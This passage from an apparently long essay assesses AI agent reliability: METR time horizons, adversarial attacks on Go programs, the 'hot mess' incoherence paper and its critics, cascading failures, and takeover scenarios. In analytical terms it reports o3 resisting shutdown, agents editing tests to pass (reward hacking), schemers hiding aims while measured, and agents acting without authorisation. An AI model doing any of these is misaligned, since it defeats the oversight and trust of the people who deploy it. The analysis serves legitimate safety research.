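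The table gives METR's estimates for several models. The middle three rows come from METR's data file, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reported it in October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original tasks) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (larger set of tasks) | 4.9 h | 49 min | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 66 min | 0.19 |
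| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 70 min | 0.10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.19 |

A user who can accept failure half the time can give Opus 4.6 tasks that would take a person a day and a half, but a user who needs four attempts in five to succeed can only give it tasks that would take a person little more than an hour.

These estimates are rough. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 nearly doubled after METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and later corrected a statistical mistake, although the model had not changed. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that plausible values for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show where it would fail.

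### Why success falls with length

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counting the minutes that a person would need. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

S(t) = e^(−λt),

where λ is the failure rate. This is the same curve as radioactive decay, so each agent has a half-life, which is its 50% horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is the length at which S = 0.8, so the model predicts

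80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32.

Our one-hour agent would have an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes.

All the ratios in the table are well below 0.32, which means that the agents fail at short tasks more often than a constant failure rate predicts. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropped the assumption in February 2026 after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data,

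S(t) = e^(−(λt)^k).

This is the original model when *k* is 1, but if *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every AI model, usually around 0.6. That value implies a ratio of 0.32^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.15, which is close to the middle of the table. A mixture of tasks could produce the same pattern, since an agent would fail early at the tasks it could not do and have a good chance of finishing the rest.

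This matters for the argument from brittleness because its 500-step calculation also assumed a constant failure rate. On a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent with a constant failure rate would succeed about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰). With *k* at 0.6, it would succeed about 6% of the time. That is still poor, but it is about 60 times better, and a system that could safely try again would not need many attempts.

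Human success rates also fall as tasks get longer, but in a different way. Ord gives a *k* of about 0.37 for people, which implies that their 80% horizon is only about 5% of their 50% horizon, so a wide gap between the two horizons is not unique to machines. People's advantage is on very long tasks. By the same formula, they would succeed about 20% of the time on a task ten times as long as their 50% horizon.

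Much useful work requires a success rate of 99% or more, but METR would need many more very short tasks to measure horizons at that level. If Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the constant-rate model gives it a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while the curve with *k* at 0.6 gives about 37 seconds. Hamilton also tried the kind of curve that METR uses, which fits slightly better. Ord reports that it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the curve with *k* does, and concludes that horizons at this level are deeply uncertain. Even 99% is a low standard compared with aviation's, where the American regulator's target is one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

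### A constant gap and rapid growth

The 80% horizon has been rising about as fast as the 50% horizon. In "How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?" (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, or growing about sevenfold a year. METR finds the two trends so similar that it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend.

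An agent's reliability can rise quickly even if the gap between its 50% and 80% time horizons persists. Suppose an agent succeeds 50% of the time on ten-hour tasks and 80% of the time on 90-minute tasks, and that both task lengths double every four months. After a year, they will be 80 hours and 12 hours. The ratio between them will be the same, but the owner will be able to delegate a 12-hour task with the confidence that used to apply to a 90-minute one.

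METR's rising horizons can be consistent with the Princeton results, because the Princeton metrics detect erratic behaviour that the horizons mostly miss. An agent with an 80% horizon of a given length might always succeed on four in five tasks of that length and always fail on the rest, rather than having an 80% chance on each. METR illustrates this with GPT-5, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest, which puts it somewhere between agents A and B. Horizons can rise because agents learn to do more kinds of task, while their results on tasks at the edge of their ability remain as erratic as before.

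Some of the past growth may also have been easier to achieve than it looked. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Moving a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Growth in an 80% horizon from a few minutes to half an hour would have overstated the underlying progress. But the recent models in the table are past that range, so further doublings should be harder to achieve and reflect more progress.

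### When someone is trying to cause a failure

Rabanser and colleagues tested rewordings and accidental faults, but not deliberate attacks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that none of METR's tasks involves another agent that competes or cooperates, and that few penalize mistakes. An AI system that tried to seize power would face opponents, and some of its mistakes would be irreversible.

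By 2023, programs had been beating the best human players at the board game Go for years, but leading programs still had weaknesses that an opponent could exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played Go badly by ordinary standards. Its best-known trick was to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo did not react to the danger until it was too late to save the stones. The trick also worked on other leading Go programs, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help.

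KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested that defence and two others: a different type of neural network, and repeated rounds of training against new attackers. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring.

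A program can therefore be superhuman and still have a glaring weakness, even in a game with fixed rules and after playing itself millions of times. This supports the claim that some unreliability will last, but it gives less reassurance that people could defend themselves against a hostile AI. The researchers found the weakness by training an attacker against KataGo over a very large number of games, and people facing a new and dangerous system might not get that much practice. Everyone who did not know the trick still lost to KataGo. Any AI system that people used as a guard might also have the same kind of weakness.

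### How quickly a weakness can disappear

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts AI systems into unfamiliar games without explaining the rules. People could solve all of the games. The best of the leading models scored 0.5%, according to the foundation's paper. A sceptic could reasonably have taken this as proof that AI fails as soon as a task is unfamiliar.

The foundation measured 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in early September, so a verdict based on the March score would have been badly out of date within six months. But the result depended heavily on the software around the model. On the same day that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, it scored 99.9% with a version that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The higher score shows what Astra can do in favourable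 conditions. Neither score measures how Astra would behave over a hundred attempts at the same game, or in a game designed to exploit its weaknesses.

AI has improved more slowly on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added longer and more open-ended tasks, and gains on tasks with checkable answers remained exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in maths and coding but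 hard when people disagree about what a good answer is.

Work inside AI companies seems to show a similar difference. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines OpenAI data on the length of real research tasks that its agents can complete with 80% success. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's measurements had predicted. Naam blames the messiness of real work, and argues that tests with mechanical scoring favour tidy tasks. Employees may also have given better agents harder and vaguer jobs, which would make progress look slower than it was. Either explanation is a reason not to assume that an agent can be trusted with a real job just because METR's curve gives it an 80% chance on a task of the same length.

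### What the third premise can still claim

The evidence supports a narrower premise than critics need. Some kinds of unreliability have lasted through two years of rapid progress. Agents still give different results when they repeat a task and are still poor at identifying their own mistakes. The Go experiments suggest that skill does not remove weaknesses that a determined opponent can find. A sceptic can reasonably expect unreliability to decline slowly in work that depends on judgement or on persuading people, though evidence from a few months of 2026 cannot establish how slowly.

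AI agents are quickly becoming more reliable at computer tasks whose answers a machine can check. The length of task they complete four times out of five has been doubling about every four months. Breaking into a server is closer to this kind of task than to persuading a cabinet minister. A critic who relies on slow progress therefore has to argue that an AI takeover would depend mostly on work like persuading ministers, and that an AI system could not get people to do that work.

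"In plain view" is also harder to defend than it was a year ago. METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and wrote in the full title of its November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The success rates that would matter most for a long and dangerous plan are the least certain, because nobody has enough data to choose between curves that differ twentyfold. Most published scores still come from a single run. Regular repeated trials of the same tasks, including some with an opponent, would show whether consistency is catching up with capability.

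## Will capable systems fail at random or by pursuing the wrong goal?

Today's agents often get different results when they repeat a task. Whether that stays true of far more capable systems affects what kind of disaster people should prepare for. A system that fails at random would cause something like an industrial accident. If it ran a chemical plant, it might open the wrong valve one night in a thousand, and the owners could protect the plant with an alarm, a second valve or an independent check on each command. A system that consistently pursued the wrong goal would be closer to the superintelligence people have classically feared. If it had learned to maximize the plant's reported output, it would have a reason to silence the alarm and open the second valve too.

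### The "hot mess" hypothesis

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, pointed out that the usual argument for extinction by AI assumes that a superintelligent machine would organise everything it did around one well-defined goal, far more single-mindedly than any human or institution does. He called this supercoherence and proposed that more intelligent agents instead tend to behave less coherently. Humans are apparently the cleverest animals on Earth, yet they constantly contradict and sabotage themselves. Language models that misbehave are almost never pursuing a clear alternative goal, and their mistakes often depend on chance or small details of wording.

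Sohl-Dickstein tested this on 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 entities in all, made up of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. Nobody ranked both, and he did not tell the participants his hypothesis. Among living creatures, institutions and models alike, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

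Sohl-Dickstein described this as a pilot study, and it is weak evidence. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood coherence differently. He asked them, among other things, how well they could explain an entity's behaviour as the pursuit of a single fixed aim. This question favours simple creatures, because a sea anemone does so little that almost any aim could explain its behaviour. He also acknowledged that people may find cleverer creatures' behaviour harder to understand.

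Even if the hypothesis is true, a less coherent agent can still be dangerous. One commenter discussing Sohl-Dickstein's essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* noted that the argument seems to need the further premise that a powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also the more coherent of the two. Humans have driven many species to extinction without agreeing on what they want. Sohl-Dickstein partly anticipated this objection by suggesting that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. A system with ten times the capability and half the coherence would then be five times as effective.

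### Bias, variance and error incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the raters' opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, was one of the researchers. They gave AI models the same tasks at least 30 times each and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely its results scatter around that average. *Error incoherence* is variance divided by error. It is 0 when a model makes exactly the same mistake every time and 1 when its results are scattered but their average is right.

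The two 90%-accurate agents from the previous section show how this works. Agent A succeeds in nine out of ten runs on every task, while agent B always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on the tenth. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, A's average on every task is 0.9, so its squared bias is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. B has no variance, and its squared bias is 1 on the tenth task and 0 on the others.

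| | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Agent B | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

When a model can only succeed or fail at a task, error incoherence is the chance that it would succeed on another try after failing. On a single task, this equals the model's success rate, so it is 90% for a model that succeeds 90% of the time and zero for one that never succeeds.

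Hägele and colleagues use this squared-error formula for coding, where they apply it to each of the automatic tests that an agent's program has to pass. For multiple-choice questions, their main measure uses the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers:

bias² = KL(y ‖ f̄), and variance = the average of KL(f̄ ‖ f)

Here *y* puts all the probability on the right answer, *f* is the model's set of probabilities in one run, and f̄ is the geometric average of those sets over all runs, rescaled to add up to 1. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and penalises confident mistakes very heavily. If both agents always answered with near-total confidence, A would score almost 1 on this measure instead of 0.9, while B would still score 0.

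### Longer reasoning makes errors less consistent

The main experiments, run in the summer of 2025, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family of models. The models answered graduate-level science questions (a test called GPQA) and general-knowledge questions (MMLU). They also tried to fix 500 real software problems (SWE-bench) and answered questions about AI safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected.

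Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions, on every type of task they tested. When they sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, its errors varied more from run to run on the questions that took longer. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers in almost every run, although the researchers chose that example for its unusually high variance.

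The experiments could have produced the opposite result, although one commenter called the finding trivial because models reason longer about harder questions and make more mistakes on them. More mistakes do not necessarily mean a larger share of random ones. If a task is beyond a model, the model fails every time, and the formula counts that as bias. If agent A's success rate fell from 90% to 50% on every task, its error incoherence would also fall, from 0.9 to 0.5.

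Hägele and colleagues also controlled for difficulty by dividing each model's attempts at the same question into those with longer reasoning than usual and those with shorter. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but error incoherence was substantially higher in the group with longer reasoning. The same pattern appeared on SWE-bench when they divided the attempts by number of actions.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. A short chain of reasoning may make only one or two of the answers look plausible, while a long chain could make a case for any of them. The extra variety would then come from the questions and reveal nothing about the models. This doubt about the cause is reasonable, and another result in the hot mess paper strengthens it. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error incoherence fell slightly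 for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be more a symptom of trouble than a cause of it. Either way, the correlation between long reasoning and incoherence can help identify when an agent's mistakes will be hard to predict.

Averaging several answers also makes errors more consistent. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For agent A, averaging 32 runs would cut variance from 0.09 to about 0.003 and error incoherence from 0.9 to 0.22. It would not help agent B. Averaging also works only where attempts have no lasting effects, which rules out actions such as deleting a company's database.

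Making a model more consistent can make it worse. *From drift to hot mess failures*, an essay on long tasks, observes that a model given a looser instruction sometimes falls back on a generic response, so its answers vary much less but may all be wrong.

### Larger models give mixed results

The evidence about model size is much less clear. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Larger models were more accurate on every group of MMLU questions. Their errors also became less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, and the trend was noisy. Results were broadly similar for two other model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, except that Llama 3's incoherence did not rise on MMLU's hardest questions.

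Hägele and colleagues also trained very small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface by repeatedly stepping downhill. They ran each model from 4,096 starting points for 2,048 steps. Larger models finished closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. They infer that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

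That inference is hard to extend to systems with more complicated training. The small models had only one objective to learn, so the experiment could not show which goal a model would adopt if several fitted its training equally well. Variance also had a slightly different meaning here, because each model always took the step it assigned the highest probability, so its results varied only with its starting point.

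### The dispute over what the results mean

In a February 2026 blog post about the paper, Anthropic argued that future AI failures might look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of goals the AI was not trained to pursue. It gave the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, by RobertM, a user of the forum LessWrong, criticized the post and the paper.

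RobertM objected mainly to the word "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent person cannot stick to a plan or make sense for long. Hägele and colleagues measure only what share of a model's errors is random, not how many errors it makes. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error incoherence would be almost exactly 1, yet it would hardly ever make a mistake and could easily be capable enough to overpower people. By the same measure, a broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent, because none of its errors would be random.

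The shutdown experiments described at the start illustrate the difficulty. Without an instruction to accept shutdown, OpenAI's o3 resisted in roughly nine runs out of ten, so its error incoherence on the pass-or-fail formula would be about 0.1. With the instruction, it resisted in 2% of runs, which would raise the figure to 0.98. The instruction made the model much safer, so error incoherence can rise when safety improves. But the figure of 0.98 does not show whether o3 acted purposefully or was confused in the 2% of runs where it resisted.

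One of the researchers replied to RobertM that the name had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researcher also acknowledged that the team had not studied whether a model's errors within a single run are consistent with one another. This is a large gap for anyone worried about loss of control. If an agent adopted a harmful aim in one run out of a hundred and then pursued it competently for hours, almost all its error would be variance, with an error incoherence of 0.99, yet in a million runs it would make about 10,000 competent attempts to do harm.

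Sohl-Dickstein replied to RobertM that having a powerful model with small, mostly random errors would be "a much better position to be in", because any unintended goal would vary between copies of the model and over time. This is a good argument that some kinds of takeover are less likely. Copies with different goals would find it harder to work together, and an AI whose goals kept changing would struggle to carry out a plan that took months. The variation offers less protection against damage that a single run can do. It might also matter less if copies can persuade one another, as the agents that coordinated in the break-in at Hugging Face may have done.

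They also disagreed about deceptive schemers, systems that hide their real aims until they can act on them. RobertM accused the paper of assuming that such systems would not arise. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently cause an outcome its developers did not want. RobertM objected that such a system would look friendly, with random errors, while people were measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein is right about a schemer that has begun to act, but RobertM's objection holds for the period before that, when developers would need the warning.

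RobertM argued that in most of the experiments, error incoherence held steady or fell as models grew. For Gemma 3 on one test, it fell in four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein said the conclusion depended on how one weighed the experiments, since two of the three main comparisons showed incoherence clearly rising. However, one of those was his 2023 opinion survey and the other used the tiny optimisers. The third, the only one to compare actual language models, had mixed results. RobertM had also overstated his case at first, claiming that coherence improved with size in almost every experiment, but he corrected this after a commenter objected.

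Hägele and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model produces text and actions step by step, and processes that do this while steering towards a fixed goal are extremely rare among all the possible ones. RobertM published a reply written by Claude, which pointed out that processes that produce grammatical English are just as rare, yet training finds them. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said his point was that developers have to work hard for every property they want. The theory therefore gives no reason to think that developers couldn't produce single-minded pursuit of a goal if they worked for it.

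The disagreement about superintelligence is mostly about what counts as good evidence. RobertM thought that short tests of small models provided almost no evidence about it. Sohl-Dickstein answered that researchers have often predicted the performance of large models from trends in small ones, and that he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. Those successful predictions are mostly about how much error a model makes. Researchers started trying to predict the kind of error more recently, and the trends that Hägele and colleagues found vary by task.

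Sohl-Dickstein conceded that the blog post was hasty and in places sloppy, apologised, and took the blame. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent, and warn that they can measure bias only where a task has a well-defined target. But they kept their broader prediction. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, suggests a future in which AI systems cause some industrial accidents and pursue misaligned goals less consistently.

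### Reward hacking

Even on Hägele and colleagues' account, capable systems might consistently pursue a wrong goal because their developers trained them to do so by mistake. The researchers divide bias into two parts: the gap between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted.

Suppose a company wants working software and rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests. The agent discovers that it can edit the tests so that any program passes. If it does this every time, it meets the training objective perfectly, and all its error comes from the difference between that objective and what the company wants. This is reward hacking, and greater capability could make it worse, because a better agent would find more loopholes and exploit them more reliably.

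Reward hacking looks like unreliability to a user because the software does not work, and it encourages overtrust because all the tests have passed. But running the agent again or averaging its answers would not help, because it did not fail by mistake. It is misaligned in a mundane way, since it aims only for a high score and has no plan to seize power. Reward hacking can also blur the distinction between random and consistent failure, because an agent that cheats only in some runs adds to variance even though it always cheats for the same end.

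Hägele and colleagues worry that flaws in the training objective will become the main source of error, because they expect both random errors and departures from that objective to shrink as models become more capable. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking. Their experiments are little help in judging how common reward hacking will be, because they chose tasks on which they thought the training objective was sound.

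### Goal misgeneralisation

A model can also learn the wrong goal from a good reward. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system's skills carry over to new conditions but the intended goal does not. The coin-collecting agent described earlier is the standard example. Its designers rewarded it for reaching the coin, which is what they wanted, but going to the coin's usual place earned the same reward, so training did not favour either goal.

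The agent's failure when the coin moved was one of both robustness and alignment. If it had started bumping into walls instead, it would have been brittle but not misaligned. Goal misgeneralisation is more worrying than ordinary brittleness because a more skilled agent would only have reached the wrong place faster.

Before the coin moved, the agent made no errors, so there was nothing to divide into bias and variance. Afterwards, if it missed the coin in every run, its error incoherence would be 0. Testing it many times on the original levels would only have made it look more dependable. Hägele and colleagues expect systems to stop departing from the training objective as they become more capable, but the coin example suggests that this depends on how well training covers the situations a system will meet later.

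One of the paper's defenders in the LessWrong discussion used goal misgeneralisation to explain why the results matter. Many people who fear superintelligence think that skills carry over to new situations more easily than intended goals do. If so, highly capable models should tend to fail as the coin agent did, competently and in the same way each time. If their failures are mostly random instead, that counts against the theory. The argument seems sound, but ordinary exam questions and software repairs test it poorly, because they rarely present a model with an alternative goal that served equally well in training. The defender called the results "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

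### How far the evidence reaches towards superintelligence

The experiments do undermine the assumption that intelligence automatically brings single-minded pursuit of a goal. The errors of leading models in 2025 became more erratic on longer tasks, and increasing model size did not reliably prevent this. Anyone who predicts that a future system will hold one hidden aim across every copy and situation should explain how training would produce such consistency.

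But an AI system could take control without being supercoherent. Human armies and governments have conquered other countries despite quarrels, blunders and changes of policy. To succeed, an AI would need to make few enough serious errors, or to recover from them. The length of tasks that agents can complete is growing rapidly, which suggests that they are getting better at staying on course. AI companies are working hard on this because customers have little use for an agent that loses track of its job. Sohl-Dickstein is right that companies are trying to reduce total error without much regard to how much of it is random, but the total matters much more to whether an AI could take over.

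Sohl-Dickstein suggested in 2023 that people should worry more about supercoherent AI if intelligence and coherence began to rise together. An incoherent system would show its faults at every stage of development, he argued, whereas a supercoherent one might seem cooperative until its goals conflicted with people's. Error incoherence alone cannot serve as a warning sign, because it can rise while a system becomes more effective. A more direct test would be to give agents long tasks in which they could pursue an unintended goal, repeat the tasks under varied conditions, and check whether failed runs keep heading for the same result. A system deliberately hiding its aims might still pass. But if failed runs converged more often as models became more capable, that would be direct evidence for the classic fear that capable systems will pursue the wrong goal.

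## Could unreliable agents cause a catastrophe without superintelligence?

An AI system can do great harm without superhuman intelligence or a hidden aim if people give it enough power, as Marcus argued in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* in 2023. He thought language models had little to do with superintelligence and did not expect machines to start rapidly improving themselves any time soon. His immediate worry was mediocre AI, meaning unreliable systems that huge numbers of people use and that companies connect to the outside world. He pointed to Adept.AI, a start-up that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software, even though the models often made things up.

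Marcus's central claim is that harm depends less on intelligence than on power, which often means access. In his example, an idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. He did not dismiss concerns about superintelligence, writing that "it's not an either/or situation" and that people should treat current models as a dress rehearsal for later ones, which may be harder to control. When a critic asked where AI ranked among the world's dangers, Marcus replied that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, but that this is no reason to neglect sepsis.

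The essay is less clear about how an unreliable system would kill large numbers of people. Its scenarios for mass death involve criminals and terrorists, who might use language models to spread propaganda, provoke a nuclear war or release a pathogen. Those are dangers of misuse rather than accidental error, and unreliability would probably make a model less useful to a terrorist.

### What makes an error spread

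Agents have far more access now than they did in 2023. Science and Culture Today's *Legal Liability for the AI Geniuses?* (2026) relays two reports from October. According to Axios, large American banks found unauthorised agents working inside customers' accounts, and some of the agents seemed to be acting without the customers' instructions. According to Wired, an employee of the contractor Accenture ran a personal Claude agent on a Pentagon network for two months before anyone identified it. In both cases, the agents gained access without the institution having judged them reliable enough to let in.

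People can't correct a system's mistake if the system acts on it too quickly. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. It had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket flames. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would start with so few missiles and reported a false alarm. The system was crude by today's standards, but its error might have helped start a nuclear war if Petrov had trusted it, or if its warnings had gone straight to a machine that could launch missiles. A launch would also have been irreversible, whereas Railway could recover PocketOS's database.

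A flaw does more damage when many copies of a system share it. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a copy of the same agent to set drug doses, and each copy has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing badly on any given day. On average, one copy will fail each day. If the failures are independent, ten or more copies will fail on the same day only about once in 25,000 years. But suppose a tenth of each copy's risk comes from a flaw that strikes every copy at once. All 1,000 copies will fail together about once in 27 years, although the average is still one failure a day. Engineers who assess nuclear plants call the shared fraction of the risk the beta factor. Nobody can measure it by testing one copy, however thoroughly, or by counting failures.

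Failures in conventional software have already caused widespread disruption. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals in many countries. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, raises a similar concern that AI agents built on the same model may share its weaknesses and fail together, and that one agent's error can pass to others in a group.

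Errors can also spread between otherwise unrelated systems when one depends on another. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow studied disasters such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve there stuck open while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee, and tightly coupled, with so little slack that a failure in one part quickly causes failures in others. He also argued that safety devices can backfire because each one makes the system more complex.

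A simple model shows how much coupling matters. If each failure causes *R* further failures on average, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R), as long as R is below 1.

With *R* at 0.5, one failure leads to two in total. At 0.9 it leads to ten, and at 0.99 to a hundred. If *R* reaches 1 or more, the failures can keep spreading until nothing is left to break. If people couple a system a little more tightly each year, it could therefore seem safe for a long time, with outages only slightly larger than before, and then suffer an enormous one.

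### What the November outages showed

In November 2026, a series of outages hit Microsoft, several banks, United Airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which stopped flights across the United States. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) attributes the FAA's outage to a router installation, JPMorgan Chase's to a software bug and Microsoft's to a shortage of network capacity, although many people blamed AI. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said he was 98% certain the outages were not cyberattacks.

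AI does seem to have contributed indirectly to some of the outages. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* attributes problems at banks and the National Security Agency to a rapid series of security patches for serious flaws that AI had discovered. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, cites a congressional official who said organisations were installing more patches at once than their systems were designed for. If so, the AI worked correctly but found real flaws faster than tightly coupled organisations could safely repair them. Perrow would have recognised the pattern, since the outages came from efforts to make the systems safer. The Cato Institute adds that leaving the flaws in place might have caused something worse.

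The outages were also less unusual than they looked. Rob Karas, an official at the American cybersecurity agency CISA, said his team compared that week with the previous 52 and found only slightly more outages than usual, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). Several famous services happened to fail within a few days of one another.

### Why most errors stay local

Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios report that AI companies had recorded at least tens of thousands of security incidents involving agents. Most were not known to have caused any harm outside the companies. Marcus reasonably asks about the rest, but the record also creates a problem for his argument. If access and unreliability were enough to cause a catastrophe, one might have expected so many incidents to do more harm than they did.

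Errors stay local because engineers and ordinary workers stop them. Circuit breakers cut off a failing section of a power grid, banks reverse mistaken payments, and doctors question an unusual dose. In the model, these precautions keep *R* well below 1. Even when the precautions fail, people usually recover. In August 2003, an alarm program in Ohio stopped working, so operators did not realise that power lines were failing. The blackout that followed left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without electricity, but most had it back within days. A continent-wide collapse of power and water would have to last much longer to kill people on a large scale.

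The record of harmless incidents is still weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 10,000 incidents have occurred without a catastrophe, a statistician can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about three in every 10,000 such incidents would cause one. At a rate near that limit, another 10,000 incidents would cause about three catastrophes on average. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the count alone cannot establish that. The record is also weak evidence about future agents with access to different systems, because harmless mistakes in test environments do not show what a mistake would do in the control room of a chemical plant.

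Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, thinks extinction is unlikely because humans are too spread out, varied and resilient. But he does expect people to die. According to Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, he thinks that letting AI companies police themselves leaves infrastructure vulnerable. The definition of catastrophe used here covers the upper part of the wide range between a few deaths and extinction. To cause a catastrophe, an error would have to reach something that keeps many people alive, spread faster than anyone could contain it, and leave people unable to repair the damage or manage without the system.

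### Losing the ability to recover

Christiano's 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like* describes one way people might lose that ability. In this scenario, governments and companies hand more and more work to AI systems, which perform well in ordinary conditions. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack disrupts those conditions, and a few systems face situations unlike those in their training and fail. These failures worsen the disruption, which pushes more systems into unfamiliar situations and causes further failures. Christiano called this a correlated automation failure. By then, people might depend on the systems so heavily that they could not run farms, hospitals or power stations without them.

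Every step in this cascade could happen with AI that is brittle and much less capable than a superintelligence. *R* would rise during a crisis, just when people most needed it to stay low. But Christiano's own version also includes systems that have learned to seek influence. They behave well while that helps them gain influence, and stop when the crisis removes that incentive. Without such systems, survivors could switch off whatever had failed and slowly rebuild, perhaps after many deaths. Brittleness could therefore explain the collapse, but whether the loss is permanent depends largely on misalignment.

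The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a slower process in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She distinguishes decisive risk, in which an advanced AI causes one overwhelming event such as a takeover, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms from AI interact over the years. For example, manipulation and surveillance erode trust in institutions, while insecure software and economic disruption make societies less able to cope with shocks. Eventually, an event that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

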